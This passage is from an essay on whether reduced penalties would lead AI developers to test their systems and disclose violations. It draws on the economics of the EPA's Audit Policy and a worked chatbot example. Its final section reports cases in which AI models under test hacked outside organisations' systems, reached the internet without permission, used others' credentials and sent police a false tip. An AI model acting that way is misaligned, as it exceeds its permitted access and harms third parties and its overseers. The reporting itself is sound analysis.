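In the example, not testing is attractive largely because the fine doubles if the company knew about the problem. If the fine didn't double, repairing a problem without reporting it would cost $0.46 million on average, less than not testing, and the company would test and repair without any credit. However, the state wouldn't learn about the problem unless it offered a credit of more than 90% for reporting it. A legislature that mainly wants repairs could reasonably start by ensuring that a prompt repair never counts against the company that made it.

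Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, analysed a harsher case, in which a firm that looks for violations makes the state more likely to detect them. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give an example. If a firm doesn't monitor its staff, five employees break the law and the state has a one in five chance of catching each, so the firm expects to pay one fine. Monitoring deters two of the five, but it also creates records that raise the chance of catching each of the other three to one in two. The firm now expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring.

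Raising the fine makes this worse. Monitoring adds $0.5 million to what the firm expects to pay when each fine is $1 million, and $5 million when each fine is $10 million.

The result depends on how much misconduct the monitoring prevents. In another version of the example, monitoring leaves only two offenders, each with a one-in-three chance of detection. The firm's expected fines fall from one to two-thirds, so it has some reason to monitor. But if the fine equals the harm divided by that chance of detection, the firm gains only a third of what society gains. More generally, Arlen and Kraakman argue that a firm held liable for everything its staff do, regardless of its own efforts, will usually monitor too little.

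Knowing that somebody might check the logs doesn't make a chatbot behave better, as it would a dishonest employee, so testing helps only if people act on the results. Pfaff and Sanchirico come closer to the developer's problem, since their firm doesn't know what harm it is causing and can't repair it until it has paid to find out. They cite the brewer Coors, which reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors disclosed this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines for a violation that, they say, it would never otherwise have discovered.

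They show that ordinary fines discourage such a search in two ways. First, a firm that looks may find harms that would cost too much to repair, and its records then make it more likely to be fined for them. Second, the firm undervalues the repairs it would make. Suppose a violation does $3 million of harm, the fine is $10 million, and the state has a 30% chance of catching a firm that has investigated and a 15% chance of catching one that hasn't. A firm that has investigated expects to pay $3 million if it doesn't repair the violation, the same as the harm, so it has the right incentive to repair. A firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay only $1.5 million, so it counts only half the harm that finding and repairing the violation would prevent.

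Their basic remedy is a higher fine for firms that didn't investigate. With a fine of $20 million for those firms and $10 million for firms that did investigate, both expect to pay $3 million if they do nothing about the harm. A firm doesn't have to disclose anything to get the lower fine.

It does require the regulator to know how hard a firm looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose some substitutes. One is to set the fine according to how the state discovered the violation. Suppose incriminating documents lead to the violation in 70% of the cases where the state catches a firm that investigated, but in only 20% of the cases where it catches one that didn't. The state could then charge 1⅓ times the harm when it finds such a document and eight times the harm when it doesn't, and both kinds of firm would expect to pay exactly the harm. (The paper describes the lower fine as one-third of the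 harm, but its sums only work at one and a third times.)

Applied to AI, this would mean that a damning red-team report *reduced* the developer's fine. The logic is sound, but it would be hard to explain to a jury, and developers would soon learn to lower their fines by leaving such reports for inspectors to find.

A more practical substitute is a rule called inverse negligence, which adds a fine for harm from any fault the firm didn't know about but would have repaired if it had. The regulator needs to estimate what the repair would have cost, but it doesn't need to know how hard the firm looked. The chatbot company's repair costs $0.3 million, so if the harm is several million dollars, the company would struggle to justify leaving the fault unrepaired.

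### A discount on the violation itself

A credit large enough to encourage testing can also make it cheaper to break the law on purpose. Suppose the chatbot company is considering a feature that would earn $2 million but that it knows is illegal. Without a credit, the expected fine is $2.5 million, so the company drops the idea. With a 90% credit, it can launch the feature, pretend to discover the violation, disclose it, pay a $1 million fine and $0.3 million for the repair, and keep $0.7 million. Conditions on the credit can limit this. The EPA, for example, refuses its credit for repeated violations and for those that cause serious harm. But a regulator may find it hard to tell whether a company knew about a violation before it claimed to discover it.

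The credit can also encourage carelessness. Suppose more careful design would cut the chance of a violation from 20% to 10%. Without the credit, this would save the company $0.25 million in expected fines. With complete immunity for violations it discloses, the same care would save only $0.03 million in expected repair costs. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* reports that environmental groups made a similar complaint about American states' audit laws. They argued that many of the protections let polluters go unpunished and removed the incentive to avoid violations. That claim has to be tested against the evidence on pollution.

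In the example, deterrence stays intact up to a 75% credit, but testing doesn't begin to pay until the credit reaches 88%. A credit between those figures weakens deterrence without producing any additional testing. A credit above 88% produces the testing but also makes the deliberate violation cheaper. As long as the fine stays at $10 million, no credit can both preserve deterrence and make testing pay.

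Arlen and Kraakman would avoid this by raising the full fine instead of lowering the reduced one. Under their scheme, firms that monitor and report still pay a fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection, and other firms pay much more. For the chatbot company, the state could keep the fine for disclosed violations at $2.5 million, which leaves the deliberate violation as unattractive as before, and raise the ordinary fine above $15.2 million. Not testing would then cost more than $0.76 million, so the company would test and disclose. The credit for disclosing would be about 84%, but no fine would be lower than the $2.5 million that a violation already cost on average.

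The method works less well on a start-up that cannot pay the higher fine, because a company with $3 million can lose only $3 million, even if the threatened fine is $15 million. Arlen and Kraakman also warn against giving all of the credit or none, because a firm that expects to fail one condition then has no reason to meet the others. Colorado's repealed defence had this weakness because it combined its conditions. Arlen and Kraakman would often give separate partial credit for monitoring and for reporting.

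They found that American sentencing rules reduced fines too little to give some firms a reason to report their own crimes. Under the federal guidelines of the time, a large firm that reported a crime, cooperated and accepted responsibility might get only half off its fine. The firm then has a reason to report only if it has at least a 50% chance of getting caught when it stays silent, and many corporate crimes are much less likely to be detected.

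### The programme that finds nothing

The calculation changes if the law gives the credit for having a testing programme rather than for disclosing a violation. Suppose the chatbot company can buy a programme for $0.05 million that produces policies, minutes and a binder of test results, but never finds anything. If the state catches the company in a violation, it can show the binder and get the 90% credit. The company pays $0.05 million for the programme and has a 5% chance of paying a further $1 million, so its average cost is $0.10 million, compared with $0.46 million for real testing with disclosure.

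Even a small credit encourages a testing programme that exists only on paper. Such a programme becomes cheaper than doing nothing once the credit passes 10%, whereas real testing needs a credit of 88%. A legislature that cautiously offers a 50% credit for "a testing programme" will therefore get no real tests from this company, and will probably get a paper programme instead.

Punishing sham programmes helps if the state can find them. If the state checks programmes whether or not anything has gone wrong, and exposes one sham in ten, the extra sanction has to exceed $3.6 million before real testing becomes the better choice for the company. If it checks them only after catching a violation, it exposes one sham in 200, and the extra cost to the company, including the lost credit, has to exceed $72 million. Regulators who want to deter sham programmes will therefore have to inspect some companies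 where nothing appears to have gone wrong.

A simpler defence is to give the credit only for violations that the company reports before the state finds them. The paper programme would find nothing to report, so it would earn no credit and cost $0.55 million, more than not having one. But this rule also hurts an honest company whose test misses the violation. With a 90% credit for disclosure only, the chatbot company would be better off not testing unless its test catches at least five violations in six. Red-teaming often won't be that reliable, especially against faults that appear only in long conversations.

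Arlen and Kraakman discuss the same choice in general terms. If courts can tell whether a firm found a violation and hid it, they prefer to give full credit to a firm that looked properly and found nothing. If courts can't tell, they see an advantage in requiring a report, because otherwise a firm can monitor well, hide what it finds and still collect full credit. But a reward for reporting first may lead firms to spend money merely to find a violation before the inspector does. Pfaff and Sanchirico add that firms may report minor harms to draw attention away from serious ones, so even a report is imperfect evidence of a thorough search.

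### Making the test compulsory

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) explain why a duty to disclose is not enough to stop firms from staying ignorant of their products' risks. In their model, a firm can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If it discloses nothing, customers can't tell whether it is hiding something or has never tested.

When disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers become somewhat suspicious of firms that publish nothing, but they can't tell which of those firms have bad results and which have no results at all. When disclosure is compulsory, customers see every result, but a test is worth less to a firm that can't withhold a bad one, so fewer firms test. Either rule can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition for choosing between them.

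The results hold if firms are liable only for carelessness. If firms must pay for all the harm they cause, however careful they were, the two rules become equivalent, because customers know they will be fully compensated and so no longer care about the risk. Full compensation is a strong assumption when the harm is to a child. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* similarly finds that the choice between requiring disclosure and relying on liability afterwards depends partly on whether the firm faces substantial liability.

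A duty to report violations to a state attorney general can discourage testing in much the same way as a duty to disclose to customers. On this theory, the reporting duty in Colorado's 2024 Act would have given developers a reason to test less.

Polinsky and Shavell note that the problem would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate testing, because it could then require firms to disclose whatever they found without causing them to test less. In the example, a duty to test means the company spends the $0.2 million regardless, so the credit only has to make disclosure better than a quiet repair. This lowers the required credit from 88% to 80%. If the government also raised the fine for a concealed violation from $20 million to $25 million, a 75% credit would be enough, and a credit of that size doesn't make deliberate violations any cheaper.

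So a duty to test, a heavy penalty for hiding the results and a moderate credit could together produce testing and disclosure without weakening deterrence. The state would still have to enforce the duty, because with a 75% credit the company would save $0.26 million by skipping the test. If the state checked one company in ten, the penalty for skipping would have to exceed $2.6 million.

Deciding what counts as a test is harder. Polinsky and Shavell mention American rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame but not the toxicity of the smoke. An AI regulator would have more trouble writing such rules, because nobody can list in advance every way a chatbot might fail. A developer could run every test on the official list and still avoid the questions it least wanted answered. The credit could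 be useful for those questions, which suggests that a legislature should use it alongside a duty to test.

### Costs outside the fine

The company in the example considers harm to other people only through the fine. Suppose the violation would do $20 million of harm to children and a repair would prevent it. Spending $0.26 million on average to avoid a 20% chance of that harm would be well worth it for society, but with a 75% credit the company still prefers not to test. A repair protects children who would use the product later, whether or not the company discloses it. Disclosure matters more to people the chatbot has already hurt and to a regulator who wants to look for the same fault in other products.

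Private lawsuits could easily change the company's decision, because a state's credit doesn't normally reduce what the company owes to others. Suppose private claims cost the same however the violation becomes public. With a 90% credit, testing and disclosing is then better than not testing only if those claims total less than about $0.27 million. Legal fees for a single serious lawsuit could exceed that. A developer's lawyer might therefore advise against disclosure even under a clause that looks very generous.

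Reporting its own violation may hurt a company's reputation through bad publicity, or help it by reassuring business customers who want evidence that somebody is checking. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that markets alone can solve the problem, since customers tend to punish a firm for the misconduct they hear about, whether or not the firm was monitoring for it. They also note that managers of public companies bear much of the burden of monitoring but don't directly pay the company's fines. An engineer who would have to delay a launch may care more about the delay than about a reduced penalty in a case that might never be brought.

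Delay matters because rivals may release first. At a 90% credit, testing and disclosing is only $40,000 cheaper than not testing. The company would skip the test if the delay lost it more than that in profit, which for a large developer would probably take only minutes.

Whether a credit encourages testing and disclosure therefore depends on the size of the fine. In the example, if the fine is below $5.2 million, no credit makes testing and disclosure pay, because even complete immunity is worth less than the cost of testing and repair. The largest penalty for a single Texas violation is far below this. The example's $10 million fine is less than five hours' revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year, so the fine would have little effect on it, and the credit even less. With a fine at the EU's maximum, $600 million for such a developer, the credit needed to make testing and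 disclosure worthwhile falls to just over 75%.

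## What happened where the bargain was tried first: pollution and corporate crime

Since 1995, the EPA's Audit Policy has reduced fines for American companies that report their own environmental violations. Researchers have had time to compare the violations companies report with the ones inspectors find, and to check how those companies behaved after reporting. Legislators are copying this bargain for AI developers, usually without several of the EPA's conditions.

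### Nine conditions and two discounts

An EPA penalty includes a punishment, called the gravity penalty, and also takes back the money the company gained by breaking the law, which the agency calls the economic benefit. Under the terms the EPA set in 2000, a company that meets all nine conditions below pays no gravity penalty, and the agency won't recommend criminal charges against it.

| Condition | What the company has to show |
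|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | It found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system |
| Voluntary discovery | No law, permit, court order or settlement required the check that found it |
| Prompt disclosure | It told the EPA in writing within 21 days, or sooner if another law says so |
| Independent discovery | It got there before an inspection, an information request, a lawsuit or a whistleblower |
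| Correction | It fixed the violation within 60 days of discovery, or gave notice that it needed longer, and remedied any harm |
| Prevention | It agreed in writing to take steps against a recurrence |
| No repeats | It had no closely related violation at the same site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites in the past five |
| No excluded violation | The violation caused no serious actual harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and broke no existing order or settlement |
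| Cooperation | It gave the EPA the information needed to check all this |

A company can miss the first condition and still get 75% off the gravity penalty. Suppose a factory faces a fine of $1.2 million, of which $1 million is gravity and $0.2 million is economic benefit. If its annual audit finds the violation, the factory pays $0.2 million. If an employee notices the violation by chance, it pays $0.45 million. A testing programme therefore saves this factory $0.25 million, but only if the programme finds a violation and the factory reports it.

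A company that misses any of the other conditions can lose the whole discount. The EPA accepts late reports in exceptional cases and may still consider good faith under its other penalty policies, but a manager who realises on day 25 that the deadline has passed can't count on either. Arlen and Kraakman warned against this all-or-nothing design, which the EPA softens only for the systematic discovery condition.

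The 21 days begin when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has occurred, or may have. Contractors working on site can count too. The company can't delay the start by not telling its lawyers, and the EPA advises companies in doubt to report and let the regulator decide. The original limit was 10 days.

The rule on voluntary discovery denies credit for violations detected by equipment the law already requires, such as a continuous emissions monitor. The rule covers only how a company finds a violation, so a company that had no duty to look can still qualify even if it had a legal duty to report what it found.

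Because the policy is only a guideline, it gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. Some companies asked for a formal regulation, which would have been more predictable. The EPA refused, partly because a policy is easier to amend.

### Why the EPA still collects the profit

The EPA gives two reasons for still collecting the economic benefit when it reduces other penalties. Companies that pay late for pollution controls should owe something for the delay, as late taxpayers do, and companies that paid on time shouldn't lose business to competitors that didn't. The agency can waive the economic benefit if the amount is insignificant.

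*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) gives a third reason. A factory that skips several months of waste sampling and then confesses still owes what the sampling would have cost, so it gains nothing by skipping the work on purpose.

The same rule would fix one of the problems in the chatbot example, where a 90% credit let the company launch an illegal feature, disclose it and come out $0.7 million ahead. If the state also took back the $2 million that the feature earned, the company would end up $1.3 million worse off than if it had obeyed the law, or $0.3 million worse off if the state waived the entire punitive fine. A state that recovers the profit can therefore offer a large credit without making deliberate violations profitable. The rule helps less with carelessness, because it is hard to estimate what a more careful design would have cost.

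### Who has used it

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. EPA (2021) put the total for 1995 to 2020 at over 10,000 organisations and nearly 28,000 facilities, or about 1,100 facilities a year. Annual totals rose until 2002, dropped in 2003, peaked in 2005 and then fell for two years, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists.

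In August 2008 the EPA tried to reverse the decline and attract more reports of violations that were doing real damage. One change offered better terms to companies that had just bought a facility and wanted what the agency calls a "clean start". New owners are probably the easiest companies to persuade to report violations, because they can attribute them to the previous owner.

Since 2015 companies have sent most disclosures through an online portal, which received roughly 500 to 620 a year between 2016 and 2020. The portal can settle some routine cases automatically. In other cases the EPA sends a letter saying it will decide whether the company qualifies for a reduced penalty if and when it considers enforcement. A company can therefore disclose and fix a problem without ever learning whether it qualified. According to National Law Review's *EPA Audit Policy Update*, the EPA's inspector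 general has questioned how well the agency can screen these less routine disclosures for serious problems.

EHS Daily Advisor quotes the EPA as saying that it denied relief under the exclusion for serious harm fewer than a dozen times in 25 years. One of those cases involved the evacuation of a neighbourhood and another the death of an employee. The number may be so low because companies with serious violations know they won't qualify and stay silent, or because the agency doesn't look closely enough to find the harm.

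EPA's Audit Policy is still in force. EPA's *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026) reports that the agency received 538 disclosures or new-owner audit agreements, covering 957 facilities, in the 2025 fiscal year. In December 2025 EPA told its enforcement staff to put "compliance first". Mondaq's *EPA Puts Compliance First* (2026) describes this as starting every inspection by asking how to reach compliance quickly and cheaply. The law firm Butler Snow's *EPA's "Compliance First" Orientation Offers Opportunity For Regulated Entities* (2026) urges companies to use the Audit Policy while this approach lasts.

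A more lenient regulator may get fewer disclosures, though, if companies come forward mainly because they expect to be caught. How lenient the EPA has become is disputed. The agency says it concluded 2,127 civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, the most in nine years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* counts court cases separately and finds them at a historic low. It also finds that administrative cases increased but carried much lighter penalties. The fiscal year ended before the December memo, so the 538 disclosures are not evidence of the memo's effect.

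### Mostly paperwork

A large number of disclosures is encouraging only if the violations are significant. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico used EPA case files from 1994 to 1999 to compare 137 Audit Policy cases, containing about 3,400 violations, with more than 18,000 ordinary enforcement cases.

Reporting or record-keeping violations made up 91.5% of those that companies disclosed, but only 17% of those the EPA found through its standard administrative procedures. Violations of one section of one law, which requires companies to notify local authorities about hazardous substances on their sites, accounted for 58% of disclosed violations. Such violations were rare in ordinary enforcement, where illegal discharges into water were the most common offence.

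An EPA newsletter highlighted one of the larger cases, in which the telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 facilities. In 511 of these, GTE had failed to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. In the other 89, it had no spill plan for diesel fuel.

A missing report can be serious, for instance if a fire crew enters a building without knowing what it contains, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared the fines that the EPA proposed before any discount. These averaged $5,674 per violation in the Audit Policy cases, $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 in court cases. Under most of the laws involved, the disclosed violations drew lower fines than ordinary violations.

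Three large cases contained 1,493 of the violations, which could have distorted these figures, but reporting failures still made up over 70% of the total when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case. A bigger weakness is that nobody knows the true mix of violations. Inspectors find illegal emissions because they look for them, and there may well be far more unreported batteries than leaking pipes in the country. The comparison does show that companies weren't confessing to the kinds of violation the EPA was focusing on.

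The pattern has also lasted. More than half of the violations disclosed up to 2020 were reporting failures under the same notification law.

Pfaff and Sanchirico offer several explanations. The most interesting one comes from the rule about profit. Suppose a company knows of a violation, and the gravity part makes up a share *x* of the total fine *F*. If it confesses, it pays only the economic benefit, *F* × (1 − *x*). If it keeps quiet and the EPA has a chance *p* of catching it, it expects to pay *p* × *F*. Confessing is cheaper when

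*x* > 1 − *p*

Whether a company has reason to confess depends on how much of the fine is punishment, regardless of the fine's size. GTE had saved only $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, while the punishment, called the gravity part, came to $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. It had reason to confess if it thought the chance of getting caught was above about 2%. If half the fine had been economic benefit, as it might be for a factory that never bought a filter, the chance would have had to exceed 50%. Requiring companies to pay back what they gained even if they confess stops them from violating on purpose, but it also leaves them little reason to confess the violations that made them money.

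The evidence for this explanation is thin, because the case files seldom show how much of the fine was for economic benefit. Pfaff and Sanchirico knew that amount in only seven cases besides GTE's. It was 2% of the fine or less in five of them, but about a third and two-thirds in the other two. Those two companies either had unusual reasons to confess or thought they were very likely to get caught.

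The risk of private lawsuits may also make companies readier to disclose reporting failures than illegal discharges. A company that confesses and corrects a reporting failure generally can't face a private suit over it, while one that confesses to illegal discharges may give its neighbours grounds to sue. Missing forms are probably also easier to find.

The study doesn't show how many companies audited themselves and kept the results private. Those companies may have found and fixed serious violations, which would be a kind of success, though the policy gives no credit for it. The best evidence on auditing itself is a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, which the EPA cites. More than half of the companies that responded said they would audit more in exchange for lower penalties. But their answers didn't commit them to anything, and the EPA was still deciding how much to reduce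 penalties.

### Inspectors and confessions

In theory, companies should report their own violations more often when they expect to get caught, and most of the evidence supports this. In *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, Toffel and Short (2007) summarise their earlier study, which found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the EPA had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled out their industry for attention. They conclude that regulators have to spend substantial enforcement resources to get companies to take part. Stafford, using data on hazardous waste, likewise found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose.

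This could partly be a selection effect, because inspectors go where they expect violations, and facilities with more violations have more to disclose. A recent inspection may also teach managers what the rules are.

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had violations on record but hadn't used the policy. It concluded that regulators can do relatively little to encourage disclosure.

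That conclusion seems too strong. Regulators had discovered the violations of every company in the comparison group, so those companies had probably attracted more inspections than a typical company. If inspections also prompted the other group to disclose violations, the two groups could look alike despite the effect of inspections. The study's finding that disclosures were mostly about reporting matches Pfaff and Sanchirico's. It also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones.

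Inspections may also affect whether companies keep the promises they make when they confess. *Virtue or Else*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports on research by Short and Toffel in which surveillance by regulators did more than threats to make companies keep their promises.

### What happens after a confession

A company that reports its own violations may get fewer inspections as well as a smaller penalty. Stafford found that facilities which disclosed hazardous waste violations were less likely to be inspected afterwards. The EPA has never promised this, and in 1986 it called agreeing to forgo inspections "fraught with legal and policy obstacles".

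Stafford's model has two groups of facilities, a good group that inspectors mostly leave alone and a target group that they visit often. A facility in the target group can sometimes move to the good one by confessing to a violation. The move could be worth far more than the discount on the penalty. In a hypothetical case, a factory is hiding an emissions violation that carries a $1 million fine and that any inspection would find. If it confesses to some missing forms and its yearly chance of inspection falls from 40% to 10%, it saves $300,000 a year in expected fines. Stafford concludes from real data that facilities may be able to disclose strategically in this way.

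Whether regulators are right to relax their scrutiny of companies that report their own violations depends on what those companies do next. Toffel and Short studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, using data from 1997 to 2003, when nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy. They found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of the disclosers and that the disclosers' compliance records improved. Toffel and Short (2011) concluded in the published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, that the reduced scrutiny was warranted.

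This is the best evidence in favour of the bargain, but it has two weak points. A compliance record lists only the violations that someone found. If inspectors visit a facility less often, or are more lenient with a company they have come to like, its record improves even if nothing at the facility has changed. The published version partly answers this objection because it also reports better environmental performance, which fewer inspections wouldn't produce by themselves.

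The other weak point is selection. A company that confesses may have just hired a new environmental manager or installed a new audit system, in which case it would have improved even without the EPA's discount. The confession would then be a sign of the improvement, not its cause. An inspector choosing which factories to visit needs only a reliable sign, but a legislator deciding whether to offer the discount needs to know what caused the improvement.

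The two sets of results differ on who benefits most. In Stafford's hazardous waste data, facilities with poor records gained the larger reduction in inspections, while in the 2007 version of the Clean Air Act study, facilities with clean records did. Both results are plausible. A company with a poor record has more reputation to repair, but an inspector may take a self-report as proof of honesty from a company he trusts and proof of guilt from one he doesn't. Either effect could also influence an AI regulator, particularly one that deals with the same few developers every month.

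### The criminal side

The EPA sets stricter terms for a company that reports a possible environmental crime. It expects the company to provide all the documents it requests and access to employees, the people who carried out the audit, and the part of the audit report that revealed the violation. The agency's promise not to recommend prosecution doesn't apply if senior managers knowingly took part in the violation or wilfully ignored it, or if management made a practice of hiding or condoning violations.

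The promise also covers only the company. The EPA may still recommend charges against individual managers and employees, so the executive who has to approve a disclosure may be the person it exposes to prosecution.

When a company discloses a possible crime to the EPA, the agency can only make a recommendation to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. An internal EPA board reviews the disclosure and advises a senior official, who makes the recommendation. The Justice Department has its own policies on companies that come forward and can prosecute regardless of the EPA's recommendation.

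The Justice Department, the Defense Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission have made similar offers to companies that disclose fraud and other offences. Toffel and Short list amnesty, limited liability, lenient prosecution and confidentiality among the incentives.

If a company is convicted, the federal Sentencing Guidelines apply. Chapter Eight, in effect since 1991, covers organisations, and a company can get a lower fine under it if it had an effective compliance programme. The EPA adapted its definition of a compliance management system partly from this chapter. The system must include written standards, people responsible for them, monitoring and auditing, training, discipline, a way for employees to report violations without fear of retaliation, and procedures for correcting problems.

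The EPA gives credit when a company's programme finds a violation and the company reports it. Under the Guidelines, by contrast, a company gets credit for a programme that existed at the time of the crime, and it has to persuade a judge that the programme was effective despite the crime. Very few organisations have received this credit, according to the US Sentencing Commission's own figures.

The sentencing figures don't show that compliance programmes fail, because a company with a good one may prevent the crime, or report it early enough to avoid a conviction, and so never appear in them. But a credit that hardly anyone receives can't do much to persuade a board to pay for a programme. Arlen and Kraakman's complaint that the Guidelines gave too little for reporting is even stronger here, because the reduction is modest and a company has only a small chance of getting it.

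### What carries over to AI

A legislature writing an AI law could copy several of the EPA's conditions almost word for word. It could give companies 21 days to report a violation and 60 to fix it, and refuse credit for violations discovered after the attorney general's letter arrives. The Texas defence has none of these limits. The profit rule would also work for a companion app that sells subscriptions to an illegal feature, since the company's accounts should show roughly what the feature earned. It would work less well when the gain is an earlier launch, because someone would have to estimate how much a two-month lead over a rival was worth.

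Developers would still face the incentive that Pfaff and Sanchirico identified. With a 25% chance of detection, a company has reason to confess only if its profit from the violation makes up less than a quarter of the total fine. The most profitable violations would stay hidden, and these might be the most important ones in a business where revenue can grow very quickly.

The EPA also gives no credit for violations found through checks that the law requires, and this condition would need changing for AI. If the EU copied it strictly, much of what red teams find would be excluded, because adversarial testing is compulsory there for the most capable models. The condition would also rule out combining a duty to test with a moderate credit for disclosure, which looked like the most promising arrangement in the chatbot example. A legislature that wants both should drop the condition and give credit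 for disclosing violations even when required tests found them.

The ban on repeat violations also suits AI developers poorly. A factory that fixes a valve can expect it to stay fixed for three years, but a developer may replace its model several times a year, and a fault trained out of one version can return in the next. If that counts as a repeat violation, the developer gets no credit for reporting the fault a second time and has much less reason to do so.

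The exclusion for serious harm is a harder choice. It stops a company from using the credit to reduce its penalty for a disaster, and victims would reasonably object to anything else. But AI laws are often aimed at serious harm, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to kill himself. If the credit disappears once somebody gets hurt, the clause gives developers no reason to report the cases that regulators most need to hear about. A smaller credit for these cases, which wouldn't protect the developer from the victim's own claim, might be a tolerable compromise.

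The biggest difference is measurement. Checking a chemical plant is not easy. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* mentions that Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks at its Texas facilities, producing at least 4 million readings. But engineers can compare each reading with a limit, and two competent ones should agree on whether the plant exceeded it.

The chatbot company's five employees have no such number. Suppose the chatbot gives a sexual reply to a tester posing as a child in one conversation in a thousand. A team that holds 500 conversations has about a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even if the team sees one bad reply, it is unclear whether the company has discovered a violation, because the law may forbid any such reply, only a failure to take reasonable care, or only a system built for the purpose. Under the EPA's rule, the 21 days would start when any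 employee first had good reason to suspect a violation, and lawyers could argue for months about whether that had happened yet.

Some AI duties are much closer to pollution limits. The four-fifths ratio for hiring software is only a rough guide, but it gives both sides a figure to argue about. It is even easier to check whether a company has published a document, notified a job applicant or reported an incident by a deadline. A regulator could already run a portal where companies disclose such violations, and judging by the EPA's record, most companies using it would report violations of this kind. The first annual report would then list hundreds of missing notices and perhaps two or three dangerous models.

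The threat of inspection will also be weaker for AI developers. The EPA inspects factories and brings thousands of cases a year, yet the violations companies disclose to it are still mostly paperwork violations. Nobody had sued under the Texas AI Act in its first six months. A developer there has little reason to fear that the state will find a hidden violation, and so little reason to report one in return for a lower penalty.

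An AI regulator could at least avoid the gap in the data that hampered Pfaff and Sanchirico. For every violation, whether the company confessed it or the regulator caught it, the regulator could publish the type, the full fine before any discount and the part of the fine that represents profit. Researchers could then see within a year or two, rather than a decade, whether developers were confessing to anything important.

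## Whether AI developers disclose what they find

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers, filed forms on government websites and sent the police a false tip. No American AI law offered a lower penalty for disclosing such incidents, and hardly any required disclosure. The disclosures therefore give some idea of how candid large developers are without the offer of a lower penalty, and of what such an offer would have to improve.

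### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online, announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to strange activity inside its research network. On 20 July they compared evidence with Hugging Face and realised that the break-in was probably the work of OpenAI's own models, which were being tested for hacking ability at the time. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

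The break-in had happened between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI went public about a week after it ended and just one day after making the connection. But Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence, so OpenAI's involvement would probably have come out anyway. A company that is nearly certain to be caught needs only a small reduction in penalties to persuade it to disclose.

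In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI described earlier warnings that the July post doesn't mention. Around 26 May an internal team saw models exchanging messages in an unintended way and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July another alert led staff to find that models had taken over an internal server. Staff shut the server down and reported the flaw to its maker the next day. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the models were on the public internet again.

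OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios put them in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Forlini (2026) pointed out that the company still hadn't disclosed everything, in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*.

A legal reporting deadline would have been hard to apply to this sequence. Suppose the law copied the EPA's 21 days, counted from the first good reason for suspicion. OpenAI's disclosure would have been five weeks late if the count began on 26 May, three days late if it began on 27 June, and five days early if it began on 5 July. OpenAI could correctly argue that it couldn't have reported the July break-in before it happened. However, the August report also describes models using other people's Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May,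 in work that OpenAI considers unrelated to that break-in.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know in early July how significant the messages between models were. If so, the problem in those weeks was that information didn't reach the people who could have acted on it, and a lower fine for the company does little to fix that. The person on call at the end of June had to decide whether to interrupt a test, not whether to admit a failure.

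### Anthropic's searches

Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. The review found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Anthropic's model Claude had got into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the first day of the review and had identified all three incidents by the second day. It began notifying the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

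Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candour than OpenAI's. The two organisations that Anthropic reached first hadn't noticed anything, so it might well have got away with keeping quiet. It had some reason to fear a leak, because an outside contractor, Irregular, had built the test environments, and after OpenAI's news journalists and politicians were bound to ask other developers the same question. But regulators want companies to fear leaks, and here that fear seems to have led Anthropic to disclose without a fine or a penalty discount.

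Anthropic's own review had missed a fourth incident, from January. Its staff found the incident in August, in additional test runs with internet access that they came across while collecting records for an outside review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September, about eight months after it happened, along with the results of a much wider search. That search covered roughly 481 million records, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to examine, and it found nothing else as serious.

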